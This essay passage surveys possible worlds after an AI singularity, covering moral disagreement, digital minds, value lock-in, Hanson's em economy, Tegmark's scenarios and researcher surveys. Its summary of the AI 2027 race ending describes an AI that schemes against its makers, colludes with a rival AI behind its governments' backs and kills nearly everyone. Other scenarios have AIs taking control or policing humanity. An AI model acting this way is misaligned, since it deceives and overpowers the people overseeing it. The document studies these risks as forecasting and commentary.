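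AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. But people might choose advisers that share their views, as politicians do, or dislike the advisers' conclusions. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, they could seem so alien that people would ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values have little reason to agree in the end.

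Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return. This gives little support to the idea that great wealth would make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. People would also have more to spend money on after a singularity than billionaires do now, since someone might want a thousand extra years of life or a galaxy of their own.

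MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. People with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to people who want to create as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one group was tiny. Compromise works less well when both groups want all the galaxies. It also requires the people with the best values to have something to bargain with, which depends on who holds power.

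Threats could also ruin a compromise. Someone who did not care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless those who did care handed over their resources. The essay suggests that superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help honest traders but also make blackmailers' threats more credible. If suffering counts for more than happiness, Forethought notes, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

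A reader named Rafael asked in the discussion thread why people should aim at a target they will probably miss rather than steadily improve the society they have. Moorhouse hoped that similar actions, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power, would serve both aims. He also warned against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, because its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed what people have ever enjoyed.

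That warning matters for a rapture, because the first condition for one is that life is very good for the people it reaches. A world could meet this condition and still be far from the best possible one. Wasting a galaxy, for example, would not make anyone's life in common-sense utopia worse. Whether those lives would really be good depends on questions about pleasure, purpose and survival.

### Pleasure and purpose

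In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If he was right, a world that guaranteed everyone pleasure would not necessarily give them good lives.

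Part of people's reluctance is probably just attachment to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. But if only pleasure mattered, it is hard to see why the other half would give up a life they knew for one they did not.

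A rich society could offer the machine to those who wanted it and leave everyone else alone. Deciding what new minds to create would be harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real freedom or growth. That future could be close to the best possible if only experience matters, and a future full of friendship and art would then waste resources. But if knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, a future of happiness machines would waste nearly everything.

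People outside the machine might have trouble finding anything worth doing. Amodei's reply, that people enjoy swimming even though others swim faster, addresses the loss of jobs. Bostrom considers a greater loss, "deep redundancy", in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life in a "solved world". Much of what people do in their free time also serves some further purpose, which machines could achieve better. A pill could make people stronger than lifting weights does, and a robot might look after children more patiently than their parents do.

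He finds several things that could still make such a life good. One is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. Experiences can also be rich, as when someone understands a difficult idea or sees great beauty. People could do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, such as playing golf, which a person can't do by having a robot carry the ball to the hole. People can also give one another purposes, as when a couple want to hear a friend speak at their wedding even though a robot might give a better speech.

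These answers suit people who like games, traditions and company, but they are less satisfying for someone who wants to be needed, such as a doctor who finds meaning in saving patients who would otherwise die. A machine could give her that experience only by deceiving her or by letting people fall ill. Technology could remove her wish to be needed, but she might reasonably see that as losing part of herself.

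### Whether the person saved would survive

Technology could also remove the feeling of boredom, but that would not make a monotonous life more varied. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a mind which never grew would look, after a few thousand years, "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". In the 1998 debate he said he could imagine living for a thousand or even ten thousand years, but would have to become something greater to live for a million. He did not object to that, but said the goal was no longer quite what it had seemed.

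Bernard Williams had made a similar point in a 1973 essay about a woman in a play who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. He argued that either she keeps her character and runs out of things that matter to someone like her, or her character changes so much that it is unclear why she should look forward to the life ahead. Williams may have underestimated how long people can enjoy the same pleasures, since few get tired of meals or friends in eighty years, but the problem of change is harder to avoid.

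Suppose a person keeps 99.9 per cent of their memories, habits and attachments each year. After a century they still have about 90 per cent of the originals, after a thousand years 37 per cent, and after ten thousand years less than 0.005 per cent. Perfect memory would not entirely solve this problem. If someone remembered everything for a million years, a human lifetime of eighty years would make up 0.008 per cent of their past.

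Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a chain of overlapping connections between one day's mind and the next, and that nothing has to stay the same throughout. Children turn into adults with very different minds, and nobody thinks the children have died. On his view, slow growth into something greater could be as good as ordinary survival, though he thought survival matters less as the connections weaken. A sudden change is more worrying. If a company scanned someone's brain and started a copy while the original was still alive, there would be two people, and the original would have good reason to object if the company then killed her. Kurzweil's plan to recreate his father from papers and other people's memories is an even weaker case of survival, because the copy could satisfy Kurzweil without having much of his father's mind.

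Forethought adds that the best experiences may be so alien that people could not have them and remain themselves, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If so, people in a rapture who stay recognisably human might have to accept lives far below the best, while those who choose the best lives might be creating happy successors instead of saving themselves. A cure for ageing would still be a great benefit, because there is little doubt that someone would remain the same person for the first few centuries.

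### Digital minds

A world could be wonderful for every human being and still be bad overall. Common-sense utopia avoids this because hardly any of its digital minds suffer, but people would have to make that happen. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could vastly outnumber people. Suppose that ten billion people each have lives worth +10, and that a trillion digital minds work for them and have lives worth −0.2. The people contribute +100 billion and the digital minds −200 billion, for a total of −100 billion. Each digital life would be only slightly bad, and the people might never notice.

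Nobody knows whether a computer program can feel anything. Some philosophers think the right computations would be enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living body. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that the trillion minds could feel, the expected harm would be 20 billion, well below the human gain, but there would still be a 10 per cent chance that the supposed utopia was worse than an empty world.

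The programs' own statements would be poor evidence of whether they suffer. A program trained on human writing can talk about pain whether or not it feels any, and engineers could train one that does feel pain never to complain. Slaves, women and workers won rights partly by protesting, which such a program could not do. Chickens cannot protest either, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might also build minds that truly enjoyed serving their owners. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this could be wrong too, if owning someone is wrong however happy they are.

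Society could also make the opposite mistake and give digital minds too much political power too soon. They could multiply so fast that, if each had a vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. The new majority might decide that human interests counted for little. And if digital minds cannot feel, people would have given up control for the sake of beings that have no interests. To avoid both mistakes, society would need to give digital minds some protection against suffering before anyone could prove they needed it, and limit how quickly they could gain political power.

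### How long it would last

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the claims behind this comparison contentious, including the idea that history has a pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity. Critics have a good case, because empires and religions that claimed to be eternal have split, changed or collapsed.

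Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove many of the usual causes of change. Rulers die, their successors want other things, officials reinterpret old laws, and rivals or rebels overthrow the state. An institution run by AI systems could deal with these one at a time:

1. It would store its values in digital form. Written rules are open to reinterpretation, so it could also store minds that understood the values and could apply them to new cases.
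2. It would keep many copies and use the good ones to repair any that became damaged.
3. It would staff itself with AI systems that shared the values, and restart them from the stored versions if they began to drift.
4. It would hold enough power to stop any rival, and spread out far enough to survive natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

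Storage is the easiest part. If each of ten copies has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in $10^{20}$. Over a trillion years, the chance is only about one in a hundred million. But this assumes that the losses are independent, and a civil war or a clever saboteur could destroy every copy at once. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of collapse from all causes below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has experience of building anything that reliable.

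The argument also requires people to solve alignment and to give one institution, or a firm alliance, more power than everyone else combined. If several powers compete, none of them can guarantee its survival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in would be possible, but that possibility weakens the assumption that bad governments always fall eventually.

Lock-in could protect a good world. A permanent ban on torture or slavery would be a great achievement, and a utopia has to last. But lock-in would preserve errors just as well. If the rulers of 1750 had been able to lock in their values, slavery would still be legal. The first people with this power might also use it in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy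 would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* thought that none of these moral questions needs an answer yet, because if engineers solve alignment and decent people control the result, humanity can think about ethics for as long as it likes before doing anything permanent. That is probably the best plan available, but it works only if nobody does something permanent first. A company that claimed distant galaxies, or a government that gave digital minds the vote, could settle a question before humanity had begun to think it through.

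It is also hard to know which early steps would help. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts MacAskill's case that choices made this century could have extremely long-lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects would be good. Ending death, for example, could keep the same rulers in power forever, or it could give people time to learn from their mistakes.

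According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. People would not need to know now what the best future looks like, but they would have to make a few rules very hard to change, such as a ban on seizing absolute power. Otherwise, the first group that felt sure of its own values could end the discussion about which future is best.

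## Other worlds after a singularity, from the familiar to the incomprehensible

People have proposed many worlds after a singularity besides utopia and extinction. Some have politics and economics ordinary enough for today's newspaper readers to follow. In others, it would be hard even to say how many people there were.

### A race and a slowdown

The most familiar worlds begin close to the present. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival almost month by month. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most capable AI is working against them. A committee of ten has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has two endings, one for each choice.

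In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI, which designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people. By 2029 most diseases can be cured, poverty has ended, and people without jobs live on a luxurious basic income. The American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace them both with a single system that will look after everyone, but the system actually carries out a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. The system also engineers human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, which sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything.

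An observer in 2029 would have had good reason to think that a rapture had arrived, since most people were rich and healthy and had done little to bring this about. It differed from a rapture only in that it did not last, which nobody could have discovered at the time by looking around.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 for caution. Researchers build a new AI whose reasoning they can read, and its descendants become superintelligent in 2028 but still obey people. China's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray its makers, and the American AI gives it a share of the resources in space in exchange for its cooperation. By 2030 China's government has fallen in a bloodless coup, and people are starting to settle the solar system. Humans stay in charge, but only a few have much say. A footnote compares the committee to C. S. Lewis's "conditioners", who can shape all later generations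 as they please.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from MIRI, the institute that Soares heads, calls only the race ending realistic and says the slowdown would need "wildly optimistic miracles". Neither ending was meant as a confident forecast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. A story with twenty steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has about a 12 per cent chance of coming true in full.

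The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but by publication he expected events to take about a year longer. In July 2026 the team followed the scenario with a recommendation. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly, and the two governments could verify the slowdown.

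Life would still change enormously. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario, economic growth roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list and credits the team's earlier scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. That success supports the early chapters far more than the endings, which depend on the goals of machines much smarter than today's. Even the wish list includes a decade of hard diplomacy, so it lacks the fourth mark of a rapture.

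### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark gave a broader survey in *Life 3.0* (2017), describing twelve scenarios for the next several thousand years. He offered them as options to debate, not as forecasts. The table groups them by who is in control and whether people survive.

| Who is in control | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence, and people survive | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
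| | Protector god | An AI improves people's lives but hides so well that many doubt it exists |
| | Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence |
| | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like caged animals |
| People, with a superintelligence | Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use its inventions for good or ill |
| Nobody in particular | Libertarian utopia | People, uploads, cyborgs and superintelligences live side by side under property law |
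| People, without a superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share what robots make |
| | 1984 | A surveillance state bans dangerous AI research |
| | Reversion | People return to a simple life like that of the Amish |
| Nobody human, because people die out | Conquerors | An AI gets rid of people |
| | Descendants | AIs replace people gently, and people think of them as their children |
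| | Self-destruction | People kill themselves off before building a superintelligence |

In four of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, nobody ever builds a superintelligence, so they are not worlds after a singularity. People survive in six of the other eight, but this count can't be used to estimate the odds of survival, because Tegmark could have split any scenario into several.

The benevolent dictator is the scenario closest to a rapture. Tegmark imagines that it abolishes poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including art, religion, pleasure and wildlife. People can move freely between sectors, each of which adds its own rules to a few that apply everywhere, such as a ban on harming others. But people cannot change who rules them, and some complain that their lives have become pleasant but pointless.

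The libertarian utopia is less secure. Machines have some zones to themselves, people have others, and many people grow rich by selling land to machines. This lasts only while the machines respect property rights that the human owners could not defend. The enslaved god scenario depends instead on people outwitting a captive superintelligence indefinitely, and on the people who control it being decent.

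Tegmark's categories are easy to understand because most of them are old political arrangements with an AI in a main role, and readers already know about kings, guardians, slaves and zoos. That familiarity also makes the list a little suspect, because a superintelligence might arrange matters in a way that no human ruler could.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson's world looks much stranger, although he derived it from ordinary economics. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he supposed that engineers learn to scan a brain and run it as software before anyone builds an AI that can do all human work. Such an emulation, or em, remembers being human and can do any desk job the original person could. Hanson then used supply and demand to work out what would happen once workers could copy themselves.

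In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) guessed that copying an em might take only minutes or hours. Suppose an em earns $50,000 a year and its hardware costs $1,000 a year to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $49,000 a year, so people keep making copies until the wage barely covers the hardware. If wages halve whenever the number of workers quadruples, the wage falls that far once there are 2,500 times as many workers, and their combined pay is 50 times what it was. The economy is then far richer, but nearly every worker lives at subsistence and hardly any biological human can earn a living. Hanson thinks em poverty would be less grim than human poverty, because ems need not feel hunger or pain and virtual luxuries cost very little.

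Employers would copy the best workers they could find, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, probably driven and unusually productive ones. The copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust and look after one another. A busy em can make a short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a spur, to do one task. Afterward the spur ends or retires to a slower computer. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so retirement at a thousandth of working speed costs about a thousandth as much. Hanson suggests that ems would come to regard the end of a spur much as people regard forgetting an evening.

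His typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, so an hour feels like six weeks. Light takes a thousandth of a second to travel 300 kilometres, which feels like a second to such an em, so a reply from a colleague that far away would seem to take at least two seconds. Hanson concludes that ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities full of computers and cooling pipes. Those who needed bodies would use tiny ones, around two millimetres tall for an em of typical speed, because small limbs can move quickly enough to suit a fast mind.

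Hanson bases his forecast of growth on history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial age. The shifts to farming and then to industry sped growth up by factors of roughly 250 and 67. Another shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson estimates about a month.

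An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Assets of $10,000 that kept pace would be worth about $41 million a year later, but someone with only their labour to sell would need charity or insurance. Growth would feel slower to ems than it does to people today, because a month lasts 83 years for an em that runs a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two by the calendar, which is up to two thousand years for his typical em, and he says little about what would follow.

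In this world, firms and clans make most of the decisions, humans retire, and the result can be harsh even if nobody is wicked. Because this scenario fits neither side of the usual debate between paradise and doom, it is probably the most useful of the detailed scenarios. It faces several serious objections, though.

The first concerns timing. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate AI would need two to four centuries to get there, long enough for brain scanning to succeed first. The estimate looks badly out of date in 2026. Scanning has also advanced, but it started far behind. In 2024 a team published a complete map of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections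 is not yet a working emulation. If ordinary AI could do an em's job on cheaper hardware, employers would have no reason to hire the em, even at subsistence wages.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected to the picture of ems as workers with wages and rights, arguing that firms free to copy anyone would copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves. Hanson replies that willing workers usually produce more than unwilling ones. That was often true of human slaves too, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years.

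Hanson also assumes that ems stay psychologically human, because brains are too tangled to redesign. But ems would have up to two thousand years of their own time to study themselves, with perfect copies to experiment on. A small change that made an em 5 per cent more productive would spread through the whole economy. After enough such changes, the ems might resemble people no more than the specialist programs in Bostrom's story about outsourced minds do. Finally, the growth forecast rests on only two past changes, a very small sample.

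### Sharing the world

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that people might keep a home on Earth. In *Robot* (1999) he described automated companies gradually taking over work, with governments taxing them to pay everyone a pension. Laws built into the companies restrain them on Earth. Machines can grow without limit only in space, where competition is ferocious, and people who want to turn themselves into something like machines have to move there too. People remain in charge on Earth and live much as comfortable pensioners do now.

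This is an ordinary political bargain, in which the party that will become weaker writes the rules while it is still stronger. It is much less clear whether the bargain would hold. The machines in space would grow, and competition would favour those that took whatever they could use. In time the tame machines on Earth would face wild machines with the resources of the rest of the solar system. Moravec's reserve could survive only if the tame machines stayed strong enough to defend it or the wild ones had some reason to leave it alone.

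Good proposed such a reason, which Vinge calls the "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A superintelligence might follow the rule because it expects to meet a greater one some day and wants a decent record. Vinge liked the idea but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. The idea also depends on the greater mind caring about the record, and nobody knows whether it would.

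Michael Nielsen gave a different reason for coexistence in the 1998 debate. He separated "Dominant AI", which takes control of everything people care about controlling, from "Limited AI", which does not. He noted that very intelligent beings do not always want to rule, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Either people or bacteria could also be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means. The two mostly need different things, and each sometimes makes use of the other, much as people use the mould that produces penicillin.

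On this view, people would carry on much as before while the superintelligence operated somewhere they had never thought of living. Vinge accepted that this could happen. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange information faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain on Earth. He also thought people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature.

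Nielsen's comparison is encouraging largely because he chose bacteria. They are too small and numerous for anyone to wipe out, they breed in minutes or hours, and human bodies depend on them. Other large mammals, which compete with people for land and water, are a more worrying comparison. Wild mammals now account for only about 4 per cent of the total weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Most of the decline in wild mammals came from farming and hunting by people who had no wish to wipe them out. Our prospects would therefore depend on how far a superintelligence's needs overlapped with ours.

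### Minds that merge and divide

All these worlds contain separate beings who own things, give orders or keep to themselves. That may stop being true if minds can merge. Vinge's strongly superhuman minds could do so through links much faster than speech, and the boundaries between them would then be partly a matter of convenience.

Vinge later described how such a world might work, in a short essay for a 1996 science fiction convention. He imagined billions of linked minds that behaved like bacteria and businesses. Bacteria pass genes to one another even across species, so a useful trait can outlive the strain in which it arose. When a company fails, its staff take their skills elsewhere, and firms merge and split as the work requires. Similarly, some of Vinge's minds would combine to solve a very hard problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps the size of a human being, for work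 that needed mobility. Minds that lost a competition would become part of the next attempt and would not have to die.

Alexander Chislenko went further in the 1998 debate. He expected large, stable systems to dissolve, and with them the idea that a thing keeps one identity. "Teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another to serve a series of purposes, would replace them. Each thread would assemble the small, specialised parts it needed and then let them go, so nothing in it would correspond to a person with a career. For example, a thread might begin as a plan to design a telescope, create an optical expert and a negotiator, and pass its unfinished questions to a successor with different parts.

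Chislenko acknowledged that changing something beyond recognition, even to improve it, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". He advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. He hoped for many minds trading freely, with safeguards, and feared a lopsided and fragile "super-Borg", named after the *Star Trek* villains who absorb everyone they meet into one collective mind. The novelist David Brin disliked the idea of a single godlike being that thinks one thought at a time. He preferred a planetary mind to which people could contribute while remaining themselves.

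It is hard to say who would make decisions in such a world. If a mind could split into a thousand copies before an election and merge again afterward, counting votes would be meaningless. Courts would struggle to assign guilt, since part of an offender's mind might belong to someone else by the time of the trial. Fast communication and copying make some blurring of minds plausible, and present-day AI systems already run as many identical copies. But nobody has joined two human minds, and thoughts might make sense only within the brain that formed them. People who stayed separate could perhaps live alongside the merged minds, but with almost no influence.

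### Survival as a component

Vinge noticed that this vision fits many of humanity's happiest dreams but also closely resembles the worst case he could think of. He wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility". A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for minds of about human ability, inside machines or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some of these might do nothing but process signals, and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very human but so devoted to a single task that today's doctors would put them in a mental hospital. They need not be flesh and blood, yet they might be the nearest thing to a human being left.

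In Hanson's economy, this could come about without any cruelty. Employers would copy the ems who worked hardest and minded least, and a few thousand rounds of selection could turn a devoted worker into something like Vinge's component. In *AI 2027*, the machines keep the office creatures to satisfy a leftover drive for approval, not for any practical use. A malicious or careless ruler could also be the cause. Bostrom counts a sufficiently horrible tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow as an existential disaster, even if humanity survives.

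Such a world would be worse than extinction only if its inhabitants' lives were worse than not existing. A component that loved its work might seem pitiful to an outsider but be perfectly content. If there was misery, however, speed and copying could multiply it. A million minds, each running a thousand times as fast as a person, would live through a hundred billion years of experience in a century.

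The best reason to doubt Vinge's version is that human minds would be inefficient components. Evolution shaped them to find food, raise children and win arguments, and they carry the machinery for all of this even when a task doesn't need it. A purpose-built program could probably process signals on far less hardware. A superintelligence would use human-like components mainly if it grew out of human minds, as in Hanson's world, or if it wanted them for their own sake. The scenario is therefore less likely than it first appears, but people can't show that its probability is low enough to stop worrying about it.

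### Machines that leave

A superintelligence might also have so little use for people that it left. *60+ Possible Futures*, a long list of scenarios on an online forum, includes two versions of this outcome. In "Far far away AI", a partly aligned machine finds it can easily reach its goals in another galaxy. In "Transcendent AI", the machine discovers unknown physics and moves into a realm people cannot perceive. A commenter who helped suggest the second version compared it to Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which advanced civilisations "Sublime" out of ordinary reality.

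Physics gives some reason to leave Earth. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so in deep space, at about three degrees above absolute zero, it is a hundredth of what it is in a warm room. A machine in no hurry might therefore be better off there. The second version has no comparable support, since by definition nobody knows the physics involved.

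Vinge once suggested that the universe looks empty because older civilisations have become so strange that nobody can interact with them. If so, singularities might usually end with civilisations departing in this way. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected a superintelligence to spread outwards in all directions, which would be hard to miss. The silence is weak evidence for either view, because the universe would also look empty if intelligent life were very rare.

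The main difficulty with a complete departure is that a machine could send a copy of itself to another galaxy and keep one here to use the Sun. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival. In the *60+ Possible Futures* entry, the distant AI comes back whenever people are about to create a competitor. People would then live under something like Tegmark's gatekeeper without ever seeing it. If the machine never returned, they would be back where they started and free to try again, perhaps with a few advanced inventions they could not repair.

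### The worlds side by side

The table runs roughly from the best understood to the least.

| World | Who decides | What becomes of people | Why expect it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in *AI 2027* | A small committee with an obedient AI | They grow rich and settle space | Researchers catch misalignment in time | What the committee will want |
| Race in *AI 2027* | A misaligned AI | Nearly all die after a short golden age | Rivals race, and training fails | What else the AI might have wanted |
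| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One AI | They are safe and comfortable but cannot change the rules | Alignment works, and one system wins | Whether comfort would be enough |
| Em economy | Firms and clans of copies | Owners get rich, and other people need support | Supply and demand, once workers can be copied | Whether ordinary AI makes ems pointless |
| Moravec's reserve | People on Earth, machines elsewhere | They retire on a pension | People write the rules while they still can | Who would enforce the rules |
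| Nielsen's separate niches | Nobody overall | They live much as before | Different beings need different things | How far those needs overlap |
| Merged minds | Groups that form and dissolve | They join in, or live on the margins | Fast links and easy copying | Who counts as a person |
| Human-like components | Larger minds | Something like them survives as a part | Human-level minds still have uses | Whether the parts suffer |
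| Departure | The absent machine, if it cares | They start again, or live under a distant guard | Better places for machines exist | Why no copy stays behind |

### Two ways to sort futures

The forum list is long because its compiler drew fine distinctions between futures. Bostrom's essay instead divides humanity's long-term future into four broad categories: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

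Bostrom defines extinction as the species dying out and leaving no meaningful replacement. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rises again without end. The cause would have to be too strong for any civilisation to learn to prevent, yet too weak to kill everyone, and he doubts that such a balance could last. In a plateau, technology levels off not far above its present state. The laws of physics do not seem to require this, and a deliberate halt would have to be worldwide and permanent. He adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might change human life so much that the result would no longer count as a plateau.

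The fourth family, posthumanity, includes any world with at least one of these features:

- more than a trillion people;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people whose mental abilities are more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum;
- near-complete control by most people, most of the time, over what their senses receive;
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare;
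- any other change of comparable size.

Almost every world that people survive to see after a singularity belongs in this family, so the scheme's four families do little to tell those worlds apart. A rapture fits because it has very long lives and little suffering. A trillion ems on bare subsistence also fit, as would a trillion minds in agony, because a population that large is enough to qualify. Bostrom was sorting futures by how far they depart from the present human condition, and he warned that "up" on his graphs does not mean better.

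In the race ending of *AI 2027*, every ordinary human being is dead, but a technologically advanced civilisation spreads through space. Whether this counts as extinction or posthumanity depends on whether the machines are a meaningful replacement for people. That is a moral question, which a historian could not settle from the facts alone.

*60+ Possible Futures* currently has 73 entries in eight categories. In 22 of them, nobody ever builds AGI (AI with general human-level ability). People die in only 8 of the remaining 51, though this count doesn't measure the odds. The longer list is more thought-provoking than Bostrom's scheme because it separates worlds that his scheme groups together, such as a hive mind and a simulated paradise. But many entries overlap or could occur in sequence. One commenter thought a hybrid more likely than any single entry, and imagined a turbulent world in which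 some people are enhanced, some simulated, some left behind and some "lazy in paradise".

The compiler offered to add any new scenario that he or she judged at least 0.01 per cent likely. This threshold could leave out most of what might happen. If there were ten thousand possible worlds, each with a probability of 0.009 per cent, none would qualify, though together they would have a 90 per cent chance. A reader also has to describe a world before anyone can add it. "Transcendent AI" is the entry closest to being indescribable, but the unfathomable part of it happens elsewhere, and life on Earth goes on largely as usual.

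Bostrom's catch-all clause covers even a world that nobody can describe, provided it involves some change as great as a 500-year lifespan. But we can't judge from the size of the change whether anyone would want to live in that world.

In the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter proposed an intermediate method, which was to list the questions on which known scenarios differ and draw up a matrix with an axis for each. Six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a superintelligence exists and whether people are in control, give 64 cells. Any empty cell represents a kind of world that nobody has yet thought through. Researchers can use the matrix to find neglected combinations of familiar ideas, but not to find questions that have never occurred to anyone.

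Simple questions can still be useful for worlds we otherwise can't describe. A forecaster could, for example, give odds on whether people are alive. But that question assumes everyone would agree on what counts as being alive. In *AI 2027*, machines kill almost everyone and store copies of their brains. A footnote suggests that only a few people "actually died", then adds "Arguably."

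## How probable are the different outcomes?

People who call a rapture the "likely" result of a singularity may mean that it is more probable than not, or only that it is more probable than any other outcome on their list, which depends partly on how they divide the list. Suppose someone gives these probabilities to the worlds that could follow a singularity:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| A rapture | 30% |
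| A good but very unequal world | 25% |
| People survive comfortably without control | 20% |
| Extinction | 15% |
| Anything else | 10% |

Suppose someone gives a rapture a 30 per cent chance and extinction 15 per cent. A rapture ranks first on their list, although it probably won't happen. The ranking can change with how they group the outcomes, even if their beliefs stay the same. If they split the rapture into one in which people keep their bodies and one in which people become software, each at 15 per cent, the unequal world ranks first. If they instead combine the two worlds in which people survive with something less than a rapture, that outcome leads with 45 per cent. Comparing two particular outcomes avoids this problem, since a rapture remains twice as probable as extinction however the rest are divided.

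In a 2007 talk, Vinge said he thought a singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, apart from catastrophes. Someone who gave catastrophe a 60 per cent chance and a singularity 15 per cent could agree with him, as long as they gave no other outcome more than 15 per cent.

The rest of the talk covered futures in which no singularity comes, perhaps because nobody ever works out how to write the software. In one, the Cold War's nuclear stand-off returns, with the danger of a devastating war. In another, people enjoy a long golden age without superhuman machines. In a third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

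### The newest survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts conducted the most recent large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

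Respondents to the survey gave a mean chance of 18.3 per cent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question and found that 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

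These answers combine the chance that everyone dies with the chance that people live on without power. The remaining 80 or 90 per cent covers every world in which people keep some control, including disappointing ones, so it is not the chance of utopia.

Respondents were more worried about misuse and inequality than about AI with badly set goals. Between 69 and 72 per cent thought that dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was about 45 per cent. This may mean that researchers doubt the third premise of the argument for utopia, about who benefits, more than the second, about the machines' goals. But concern reflects severity as well as probability, so the answers can't show which premise researchers think is less likely to hold.

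The survey's question about extinction was not conditional on a singularity. Respondents also forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2042. HLMI is a weaker condition than a singularity, since machines could outperform every worker without making technology advance too fast for people to follow.

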